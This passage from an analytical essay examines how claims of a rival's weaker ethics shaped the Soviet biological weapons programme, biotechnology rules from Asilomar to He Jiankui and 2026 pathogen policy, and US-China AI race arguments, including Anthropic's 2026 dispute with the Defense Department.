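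Zilinskas credits the programme's survival to General Yefim Smirnov, who ran it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. For decades the Soviet state had suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, which left Soviet biology far behind. Ovchinnikov apparently saw military money as the quickest way to catch up. He is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered him the programme's most influential advocate.

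Ovchinnikov could warn officials that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new germs. Like the engineers and agencies that profited from other races, he had a reason to want the rival's programme to be real, because it would help him get the larger budget he wanted for biology.

At the end of 1971 the Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, including laboratories under the defence, agriculture and health ministries. Leitenberg writes that seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

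These weapons were bombs and spray tanks for aircraft that could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a germ warhead on an intercontinental missile. The likely targets were Europe and China, and many of the scientists interviewed thought the weapons were meant for China.

### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Anthrax mainly infects livestock, but people who inhale the spores usually die within days unless they get antibiotics quickly. The military did not tell even local health officials about the leak, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that they could have saved more patients if they had known. According to the publisher's account of Guillemin's *Anthrax*, the government blamed tainted black-market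 meat and reported 64 deaths.

American intelligence suspected the plant, but Meselson, whom officials consulted, had doubts. According to the National Security Archive, he distrusted the reports because they were mostly second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1992 Meselson went to Sverdlovsk to investigate. His team interviewed doctors and bereaved families, visited cemeteries and examined autopsy specimens.

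*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most fell within a narrow strip running from the plant to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. A cloud of spores would leave this pattern, whereas bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought it. The team found that at least 66 people had died. The true number may be higher, since the KGB had removed hospital records.

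The usual explanation for the leak is a faulty air filter. This account comes partly from Kanatjan Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States. He was not at the plant when the leak happened.

Sverdlovsk was one of several accidents. In the late 1930s a researcher who had unknowingly caught plague travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died. In the early 1970s smallpox from an open-air weapons test infected someone on a passing research ship. That person carried it to the port of Aralsk, where it killed several people. Secrecy made such accidents more dangerous, much as it had for the villagers downstream from Mayak.

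### The admission of 1992

A defector told Britain about the programme in 1989. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions in 1990 and 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials pressed Moscow to end it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. According to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), internal papers show his colleagues debating how to keep up the deception. Gorbachev was lying about biological weapons while he signed and kept major nuclear agreements, so a general judgment of his character would have predicted his conduct on only one of the two.

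In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, admitted that the programme had existed, and in April he banned offensive research. But the officers who had run the programme kept their posts. Talks about access to military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of them were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that by 2012 Russia was again officially denying ever having had an offensive programme. Nobody outside Russia can say for certain whether all the work ended, or when.

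### What Soviet scientists believed

"We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek writes in his memoir, *Biohazard*. He and his colleagues knew that an army medical institute had opened at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the old centre of the American programme, and employed former weapons scientists. Biopreparat hid weapons work behind a civilian front, so they assumed the Americans were doing the same.

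The former Soviet weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had all been required to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union must therefore do so too. Some thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. The Soviet Union had also been accusing the United States of germ warfare in its propaganda since 1949, most famously in Korea. Leitenberg calls all of these accusations fabrications.

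In 1949 Lewis Strauss argued that atheists would not give up a weapon on moral grounds. Soviet scientists who had spent twenty years hearing claims of American germ attacks had a similar reason to think Nixon was lying when he renounced biological weapons. They wrongly predicted what the United States would do from their judgment of its character.

Some Soviet officials continued to claim that the United States had a biological weapons programme even after a Soviet delegation had inspected American sites. In December 1991 thirteen officials, Alibek among them, toured four sites that their intelligence service considered suspicious. One supposed test chamber held road salt, which a colonel confirmed by tasting it. Alibek saw rusty doors and thick dust, and he went home convinced that the Americans had ended their programme. His military colleagues were not persuaded. The head of Biopreparat,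 who needed an American programme to justify his own, helped to write a summary saying that the visit had proved there was one. On-site inspection would probably have helped the convention, but it could not have persuaded officials whose budgets depended on the claim that an American programme existed.

Alibek later decided that the most senior Soviet leaders must have known the truth and had used the story to make their scientists work harder. This is a guess, and he had a motive for making it, because he wanted to explain his own part in the programme. Zilinskas suggests, more narrowly, that intelligence chiefs who saw the raw reports knew the Americans had stopped but may not have told the generals and politicians.

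### The American disinformation

From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons, they used a double agent to report that a secret offensive programme was continuing. *Polyakov’s Run* (Garthoff, 2000) identified Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, as one source of the false reports. Other parts of the government, including the CIA, learned of the operation only in early 1971.

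| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1967 | | Secret decree calls for preparations to match American chemical and biological work |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons, but the false reports continue | |
| 1970 or early 1971 | | Ovchinnikov proposes using genetic engineering for weapons |
| Mid-1971 | The false reports stop | |
| Late 1971 | | Central Committee approves the expansion |
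| April 1972 | Signs the convention | Signs the convention |
| 1975 | Senate investigators reveal the CIA's hidden stocks | The convention comes into force and the programme violates it |

The false reports could have influenced the decision, because they reached Moscow while officials were still deliberating. Wampler thinks the news of the CIA's hidden stocks was probably an important motive too, but it came out more than three years after the Central Committee had acted, so it can only have reinforced existing suspicions.

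Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that the disinformation did not affect the decision to break the treaty. He adds that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, and that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the American reports. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, however, so the omission is weak evidence about what leaders believed in 1971. In their joint history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake". The Federation of American Scientists summarises the book's argument as being that the operation may have strengthened a belief Soviet officials already held, and the evidence seems to support no stronger claim.

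### Did the rival exploit American restraint?

On one reading, a less scrupulous Soviet Union took advantage of a decent United States. The Soviet Union broke the convention for as long as it was a member, and Western intelligence learned little about the programme for most of that time. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would go along with the capitalists for a while, continue its military programmes and take a harder line in the 1980s. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack. In a European war with little use of nuclear weapons, Soviet forces could have sickened the defenders of ports and airfields and captured the facilities intact.

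This reading holds only if American restraint gave Moscow something it would not otherwise have had. The Soviet programme had already existed for four decades, including the whole life of the American one, so restraint did not create it. Continuing the American programme might even have led to a larger Soviet one, because Soviet planners habitually copied American weapons. The reading also requires Soviet leaders to have known that the United States had stopped. If they believed their own intelligence briefings, they were trying to keep up with a programme that did not exist, which is a different fault from exploiting American good faith. Some people in Moscow may have believed the briefings while others knew the United States had stopped and took advantage of it.

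On the other reading, the United States gave up something it did not need, and the people whom the Soviet weapons are known to have killed were Soviet citizens. This argument depends on whether American germ weapons would have deterred a biological attack any better than the nuclear and chemical weapons that the United States kept. Nixon's advisers thought not. The limited range of the Soviet weapons supports their view for American territory, but less so for Europe, which lay within range. No war tested the point, and Moscow's failure to use the weapons against NATO does not prove that it never would have. The deaths at Sverdlovsk show that the programme endangered the Soviet Union itself, but they don't show that NATO was safe from it.

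The second reading is stronger on what the United States lost, mainly because nobody has identified an occasion when its own biological weapons would have helped. But the United States lost little by renouncing them because it had other ways to answer an attack. It could not have relied on those if it had renounced a technology that gave lasting power to whoever kept it. The case is also strong evidence against relying on a signed treaty when nobody can check compliance.

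A record of how the Politburo interpreted Nixon's announcement would settle much of the argument about motive. But Zilinskas reports that all Soviet documents from the time about the offensive programme remain classified, and that the officers and officials who ran it have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or was offensive.

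## Gene editing and biotechnology: the claim that a rival has weaker ethics

People who claimed moral superiority in the nuclear and space races mostly compared political systems. In biotechnology, people have often made the narrower claim that a rival's scientists follow weaker ethical rules and will therefore get results sooner. This claim is easier to check than one about freedom and tyranny, because countries write down their research rules and sometimes enforce them.

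### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers and spread. In 1973 scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, and in July 1974 an Academy committee publicly called for a large category of experiments to stop.

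The committee, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers not to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and not to splice in DNA from animal viruses. It urged caution about other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique, so some of the people asking for the pause were ahead in the race.

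About 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these principles in 1976 and relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

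Rivalry was common at the time, but mostly between laboratories. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued at Asilomar for dropping the pause. The pause held partly because it was short and narrow, and because few laboratories had the necessary skills. Most of those laboratories also depended on a small number of public funders. A scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the result, which gave the others a crude form of verification.

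The guidelines came under more strain when several teams raced to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier before NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. The next year a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory for the high containment that work with human DNA required. Scientific credit and commercial prospects were enough to create this pressure, without any claim that a competitor had worse ethics.

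Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly preparing to use genetic engineering in weapons. The organisers had left that subject off the agenda. Scientists who needed to publish could restrain one another through the research pause, but it did not restrain a state working in secret.

### Falling behind on stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Extracting them destroys an embryo, so Bush allowed funding only for cell lines that already existed. Critics warned that Britain, Singapore and South Korea would take the lead.

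These rivals were friendly countries, and the critics did not usually accuse them of having worse values. The claim of a moral difference came from Bush's supporters, who used it to defend keeping a restriction even if other countries moved ahead. People who believed that destroying an embryo was wrong did not think a foreign lead justified it.

In May 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk announced that he had made 11 stem-cell lines matched to individual patients. Days later the House of Representatives voted to loosen Bush's rule, though the bill was already under way and Hwang's news may not have changed any votes. Bush vetoed the bill in 2006. By then Hwang had admitted using eggs from women in his own laboratory, which was an ethical failure. Investigators at his university had also found that he had fabricated the cell lines, so South Korea did not have the lead that Americans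 feared.

President Obama lifted the restriction on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in March 2009. He warned that if the American government failed to invest, other countries "may surge ahead of ours", but he spoke mainly about treating disease and had promised the change during his campaign. Fear of rivals was an additional argument for a decision he would have made without it.

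### "Sputnik 2.0"

CRISPR, a gene-editing tool developed in 2012, guides an enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. Scientific American's *CRISPR Gene-Editing Tested in a Person for the First Time* reports that on 28 October 2016 a team led by Lu You at Sichuan University gave a lung cancer patient immune cells in which it had used CRISPR to disable a gene that holds back their attack on tumours. Patients do not pass such changes on to their children.

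Carl June, who was leading a similar trial at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted that the news would trigger "Sputnik 2.0", a biomedical duel between China and the United States. Splinter noted that a federal biosafety panel had approved June's trial, but that the trial still faced other regulatory hurdles. June welcomed the competition because he thought it usually improved the product. He did not call for weaker rules, and his team did not treat its first patients until 2019.

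In January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that at least 86 Chinese patients had received edited cells, under the headline "China, Unhampered by Rules, Races Ahead in Gene-Editing Trials". The headline exaggerated a real difference. A Chinese hospital's own ethics committee could approve a trial that would have needed federal review in the United States. But faster approval does not prove that patients were less safe. A team led by Lu reported in 2020 that its edited-cell treatment had caused no serious harm in 12 patients, though that is too few to reveal rare dangers.

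Despite China's head start, the American company Vertex and its Swiss-founded partner CRISPR Therapeutics won the first approval anywhere for a CRISPR treatment, in 2023. The treatment is for inherited blood disorders, and its trials had gone through Western regulators.

### The He Jiankui case

The strongest evidence for the image of China as a place without rules came in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Edits made this early can pass to later generations. The fathers in He's trial had HIV, but doctors could already prevent them from infecting their children by washing the sperm, so the girls had little to gain from an untested procedure.

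China did have a rule against what He did. The table compares the law in three countries at the time.

| Country | Position in 2018 on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| China | Health ministry rules from 2003 prohibited it | Administrative penalties, with no specific crime |
| United States | A budget provision, renewed yearly since 2015, barred regulators from considering applications | No specific crime, though an unapproved trial would be illegal |
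| Britain | An Act of Parliament prohibited it | Up to ten years in prison |

China's main weakness was enforcement. Investigators in Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and arranged for other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. He was on leave from his university and did not enter the trial in a public registry until November, after the twins were born. The investigators blamed his pursuit of fame, a conclusion that suited the government. The health news site STAT later reported on documents suggesting that public research money may have paid for some of the work. The website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had at first praised the births as a milestone, then deleted the article.

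Foreign scientists also missed chances to stop He, so a failure of Chinese ethics alone cannot fully explain the case. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, told the Associated Press that he had been in China when participants gave their consent, though his lawyers later denied that he had done human research on the project. In April 2018, the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy. Mello objected privately but stayed on as an adviser for months. Several scientists at Stanford knew of He's intentions, and the university later cleared them of misconduct. Rice and Stanford had trained He, who cited a 2017 report by the American national academies that had not ruled out editing embryos under strict conditions.

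The Chinese response was severe. Within a day of the news, 122 Chinese scientists signed a letter condemning the experiment. The government charged He with "illegal medical practices" (Center for Genetics and Society, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*), and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. In March 2021, implanting an edited human embryo became a specific offence under Chinese criminal law, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. American federal law had no such offence at the time.

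Other countries responded with recommendations rather than a treaty. In March 2019 Paul Berg, 45 years after his first call for a pause, joined 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries in calling for a moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. The World Health Organization set up an expert committee, which published its advice in 2021. In mid-2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but the Russian health ministry called this premature and he is not known to have gone ahead. Neither Russia nor China, both under authoritarian governments, used He's breakthrough to start the race that some people feared.

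Writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Drexel argues that the AI race is ending the West's monopoly over international norms in bioethics. China may well gain influence over those norms, but its later law moved it closer to Britain's position on embryo editing.

### The commission's case for winning

In 2022 Congress asked the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a group of legislators and outside experts, how to preserve American leadership in the field. In its 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, the commission warned that the United States was falling behind in key areas and might never catch up if it did not act within three years. It proposed spending at least $15 billion over five years to speed up American innovation, along with measures to slow China down.

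The Chinese share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology rose from 13 per cent in 2010 to 60 per cent in 2023, while the American share fell from 45 to 7 per cent. Companies based in China launched 28 per cent of clinical trials in 2023, up from 3 per cent ten years earlier. In an industry survey, 79 per cent of American drug companies depended on Chinese contractors for some of their manufacturing. The commissioners were not entirely consistent about the overall position, since they also wrote that the United States "enjoys the global lead" for now.

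Much of their case was about security. They imagined Beijing withholding a cancer drug during a crisis over Taiwan, which would be a threat whatever the ethics of the scientists who invented the drug. They also made a moral claim, that the American military must develop biotechnology in line with American values before the Chinese Communist Party develops it "without ethical constraints". Their best evidence for this was the Chinese state's collection of genetic data from millions of people in Xinjiang to identify Uyghurs, a Muslim minority it has persecuted.

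The commission used the He case less carefully. It called him an "ostensibly rogue" scientist, said he was already back in the laboratory after a brief imprisonment, and presented his experiment as a sign that Chinese scientists were turning to gene editing for "population improvement". It left out the rules he broke and the later criminal law, and it treated him as evidence of China's aims even though China had imprisoned him.

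The commissioners did not conclude that Americans should copy a less scrupulous rival. They wrote that sacrificing values for short-term gains would endanger American leadership, and asked the Pentagon to define ethical principles covering informed consent, reversibility and changes that soldiers could pass to their children. Their proposals on regulation went in both directions:

| Proposal | Likely effect on safety restraint |
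|---|---|
| Exempt products that are similar to ones already reviewed, or that conventional methods could produce | Looser |
| Let developers and regulators try out new testing methods in short trials | Could be either |
| Hire more staff to review new kinds of product | Faster review without a lower standard |
| License all laboratories in the two highest biosafety classes | Tighter |
| Enforce the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which was then voluntary | Tighter |

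The case for the exemptions hardly depends on competition with China. More than 15 federal offices and programmes help regulate biotechnology, and the commissioners described how agencies passed the developers of one kind of engineered mosquito back and forth for nearly ten years. If a product is as safe as one already on the market, repeating the whole review wastes time even in a country with no rivals. But regulators may misjudge which products are similar enough to exempt.

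Competition more clearly influenced what the commissioners said about moratoria. They called moratoria blunt tools that made innovators lose time, money and public trust, and gave the early pause in genetic engineering as an example. They wrote that the United States could not risk developing safety rules in "stops and starts" while China was advancing. However, the scientists at Asilomar used that pause to work out rules that let research continue, and may have gained public trust by doing so.

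By late 2026 the government had adopted only parts of this plan. In December 2025 Congress restricted federal dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers, to protect security rather than to improve laboratory safety. The commission had wanted more regulators, but BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that the commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff. These cuts probably slowed American biotechnology more than an ethics rule would have.

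The guidelines that grew out of Asilomar are also due for replacement. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy that would cover all biological hazards, not just engineered DNA, and remove "red tape" for low-risk research. NIH's main reason was how much science had changed in 50 years.

### Distrust as a reason to tighten rules

One month after the commission reported, President Trump used a similar distrust of China to restrict research. His order of 5 May, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, other "countries of concern" and any country without adequate oversight. Such research makes a germ more harmful or more transmissible, often to learn how it might evolve. The order also suspended federally funded work of this kind in the United States until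 officials had written a new policy.

In his order, Trump blamed the Biden administration for funding research in places with little "reasonable expectation of biosafety enforcement", and cited COVID-19 as a warning. Many American officials suspected that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, though scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. Trump accused foreign laboratories of carelessness rather than cruelty. A careless laboratory abroad can start an epidemic that reaches Americans, so the United States would gain nothing by lowering its own standards to match.

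The domestic suspension rested on the danger of the research itself, not on distrust of China. Trump's predecessor had also issued a broader oversight policy in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, that policy was due to take effect the day after Trump's order, and universities had prepared for it. Trump told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

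They missed the deadline by almost eleven months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 28 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. Research that might prove dangerous needs a risk assessment and a review by a single independent federal board. A scientist who fails to report unexpected dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

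The policy does not yet control research that receives no federal money, and it exempts most work done purely on computers. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who thought the policy could help bring other countries up to American standards. But he argued that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps detect and treat disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the wording was too vague.

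Agencies still have to write their own detailed rules. The policy gives them 180 days, which would end in January 2027, but *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) gives the deadline as 120 days, or late November. Research that NIH had already flagged remains suspended until those rules and the new board are in place.

Ending American funding keeps Americans from paying for a foreign accident, but it does not necessarily make one less likely. A grant can require a laboratory to report its results and accept inspections. If the laboratory continues its work with other money, the United States loses that influence.

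### The new embryo-editing companies

By 2026 some of the strongest pressure to edit embryos was coming from the United States. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that had considered developing the technology for human pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. It also quotes an invitation to a conference on the subject, whose writer expected future historians to call the meeting the moment when humans "seized control of their own evolution". Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that in September the new company was testing its methods on cells in New York, hoping to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

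These companies mostly present their work as a way to prevent inherited disease. It is unclear whether any of them relies on the argument that a less ethical country will act first, although Manhattan Genomics took its name from the wartime bomb project. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive had looked for places where it could legally do the work, including the United Arab Emirates. An American company that moves abroad for this reason is taking advantage of differences in national rules, but the pressure to edit embryos comes from its own founders and investors.

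Mainstream scientific organisations still oppose creating more gene-edited children soon, but they encourage careful basic research (Michigan Public, 2025). In May 2025, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. One was the industry's main international trade group. Its members would gain from a commercial race if the technology worked, but they could lose public support for their existing treatments if a child came to harm.

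### When the claim changes the rules

Claiming that a rival has weaker ethics tends to support looser rules when people expect the winner to keep most of the benefit and see the safeguard mainly as a delay. It tends to support tighter rules when an accident in the rival's work could harm everyone, or when one's own government is funding that work. This helps explain how the US government could use distrust of China in 2025 both to argue for faster product approvals and to stop funding dangerous research.

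The claim's role in tightening restrictions is easier to document than its role in loosening them. Trump's order cut off funding and gave weak foreign oversight as a reason. But it is hard to find an American safety rule that officials dropped because they thought Chinese researchers were less ethical. June's trial went through its reviews despite the talk of Sputnik, Obama had other reasons to fund stem-cell research, and the commission could defend its exemptions without mentioning China. The claim may have had more influence on budgets and on people's willingness to consider another moratorium.

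People making these claims have rarely measured the gap. The commission counted Chinese papers, patents, trials and investments, which show how fast a country is moving but not how well it protects patients or prevents leaks. It also admitted that the American government does not routinely evaluate its own biosafety tools, and so does not know how much safety they provide. Countries can be compared on their rules for high-risk laboratories, which Global BioLabs, a project run by researchers in London and Virginia, scores. However, good rules can coexist with poor practice, as they did in Shenzhen.

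The 2026 pathogen policy requires the funding agency to assess whether a foreign institution meets American safety standards, unless the proposed project is in China or another country of concern. The ban applies automatically to projects in those countries, so no agency has to find out how safe the laboratory is.

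## Competition with China in the AI debate

Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are American, and their main foreign rivals are Chinese. Since 2024, American executives and officials have often argued that the United States must stay ahead of China. Some say that democracies should decide how AI is used, while others talk only about power or sales. The people who make the strongest moral claims have often not asked for the weakest rules.

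### What the companies argued

In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". He wanted better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, and clearer export rules. He also wanted international norms focused on safety, which he thought would require talking to China. He used this moral-superiority framing to ask for investment, but did not ask anyone to drop a safeguard.

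Three months later Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, set out a fuller strategy in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy on its own. He therefore argued that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep the chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. The physicist Max Tegmark called this a delusion, because he thought nobody yet knew how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build.

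In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to make such models, and he considered export controls on chips more important than ever. After an international AI summit in Paris the next month, Anthropic said that democratic societies must lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it for "global military dominance".

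In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". The new principles still included human oversight and respect for international law.

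It is hard to tell how much those values affected Google's decision. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to American defence agencies that November. A company that wanted similar contracts would have had a reason to change its rules even if China had been a democracy. The appeal to values is also a poor reason to drop the surveillance promise, since a country that respects human rights can compete without surveillance that breaks international norms. The appeal may have mattered more as an explanation for Google's own staff, who had forced the company to make the promises.

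OpenAI used similar language to support legal requests in the March 2025 submission that contrasted American-led AI with "autocratic, authoritarian AI". It asked for developers that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government to get relief from state AI bills, of which it counted 781. It also asked to be allowed to train models on copyrighted works, warning that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese companies could do this and American ones could not. Newspapers and authors were already suing OpenAI over its training data, so it would have wanted that permission whatever China did.

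Anthropic made the most detailed version of the moral case. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on its national security policy, told senators in December 2025 that current decisions would determine whether advanced systems were built in democracies or authoritarian states (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a longer paper published in May, argued that the type of government might matter more for AI than for earlier technologies because authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch and punish others, and AI might remove that need. The company pointed to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities.

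The paper also argued that a large American lead would make AI safer, because if Chinese laboratories were level or close behind, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument. Anthropic wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly through tighter export controls and action against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in these measures, which would hold back its competitors.

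### What governments argued

At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance attacked safety rules, saying that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry. He made moral claims only when he warned other countries that buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments would let those governments into the buyers' information systems. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused to.

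In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This argument is about power and markets, although American values appear in the passages on free speech and on models that anyone can download. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes the plan as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. The plan also recommended research on controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

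The China argument did poorly when Congress considered blocking state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. Supporters said that differing state rules would slow American companies while China advanced. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the provision's main champion, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost. But many Republicans cared more about protecting children, musicians and the powers of their own states than about competing with China. Amodei, who had been urging democracies to stay ahead of China, also opposed the provision, calling it too blunt in the New York Times.

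After a second attempt in Congress to block state AI laws failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The order stated that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win a race against adversaries. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Some of the laws that could be challenged are safety restraints, including a California law that requires the largest developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

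| Text | Main appeal | What its author wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2024 | Values and power | Investment and international safety norms |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Values and military power | A lead for democracies and export controls |
| Google, February 2025 | Values | Removal of its promises on weapons and surveillance |
| Vance, February 2025 | Power and markets, with values used against Chinese suppliers | Fewer safety rules |
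| OpenAI, March 2025 | Values and markets | Relief from state laws and access to copyrighted works |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly power and markets | Fewer rules, but more testing for security risks |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Power and markets | Court challenges to state laws |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Values and power | Export controls and a lead large enough to allow caution |

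### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

A year after Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance, Anthropic appealed to democratic values to keep limits on both. The military was already using Claude for classified work, and the company had a contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

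Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to change its mind. He threatened to force it to cooperate under a Cold War law on defence production, or to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Amodei replied that he believed deeply in using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries", but that mass surveillance at home was "incompatible with democratic values". He objected to autonomous weapons for a more practical reason, which was that he thought current models were too unreliable. He offered to help the Pentagon with research on making them dependable.

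Pentagon officials said that they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose and that the law already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. They thought a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the official in charge of defence research, told CBS News that the country had to prepare for what China was doing. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, because voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Amodei's best answer was that the law had not caught up with AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published in June, points out that American agencies can legally buy people's data in bulk and that AI makes such data far more revealing.

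About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the label after the deadline passed. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that night. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, though Altman said it also reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance after criticism. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

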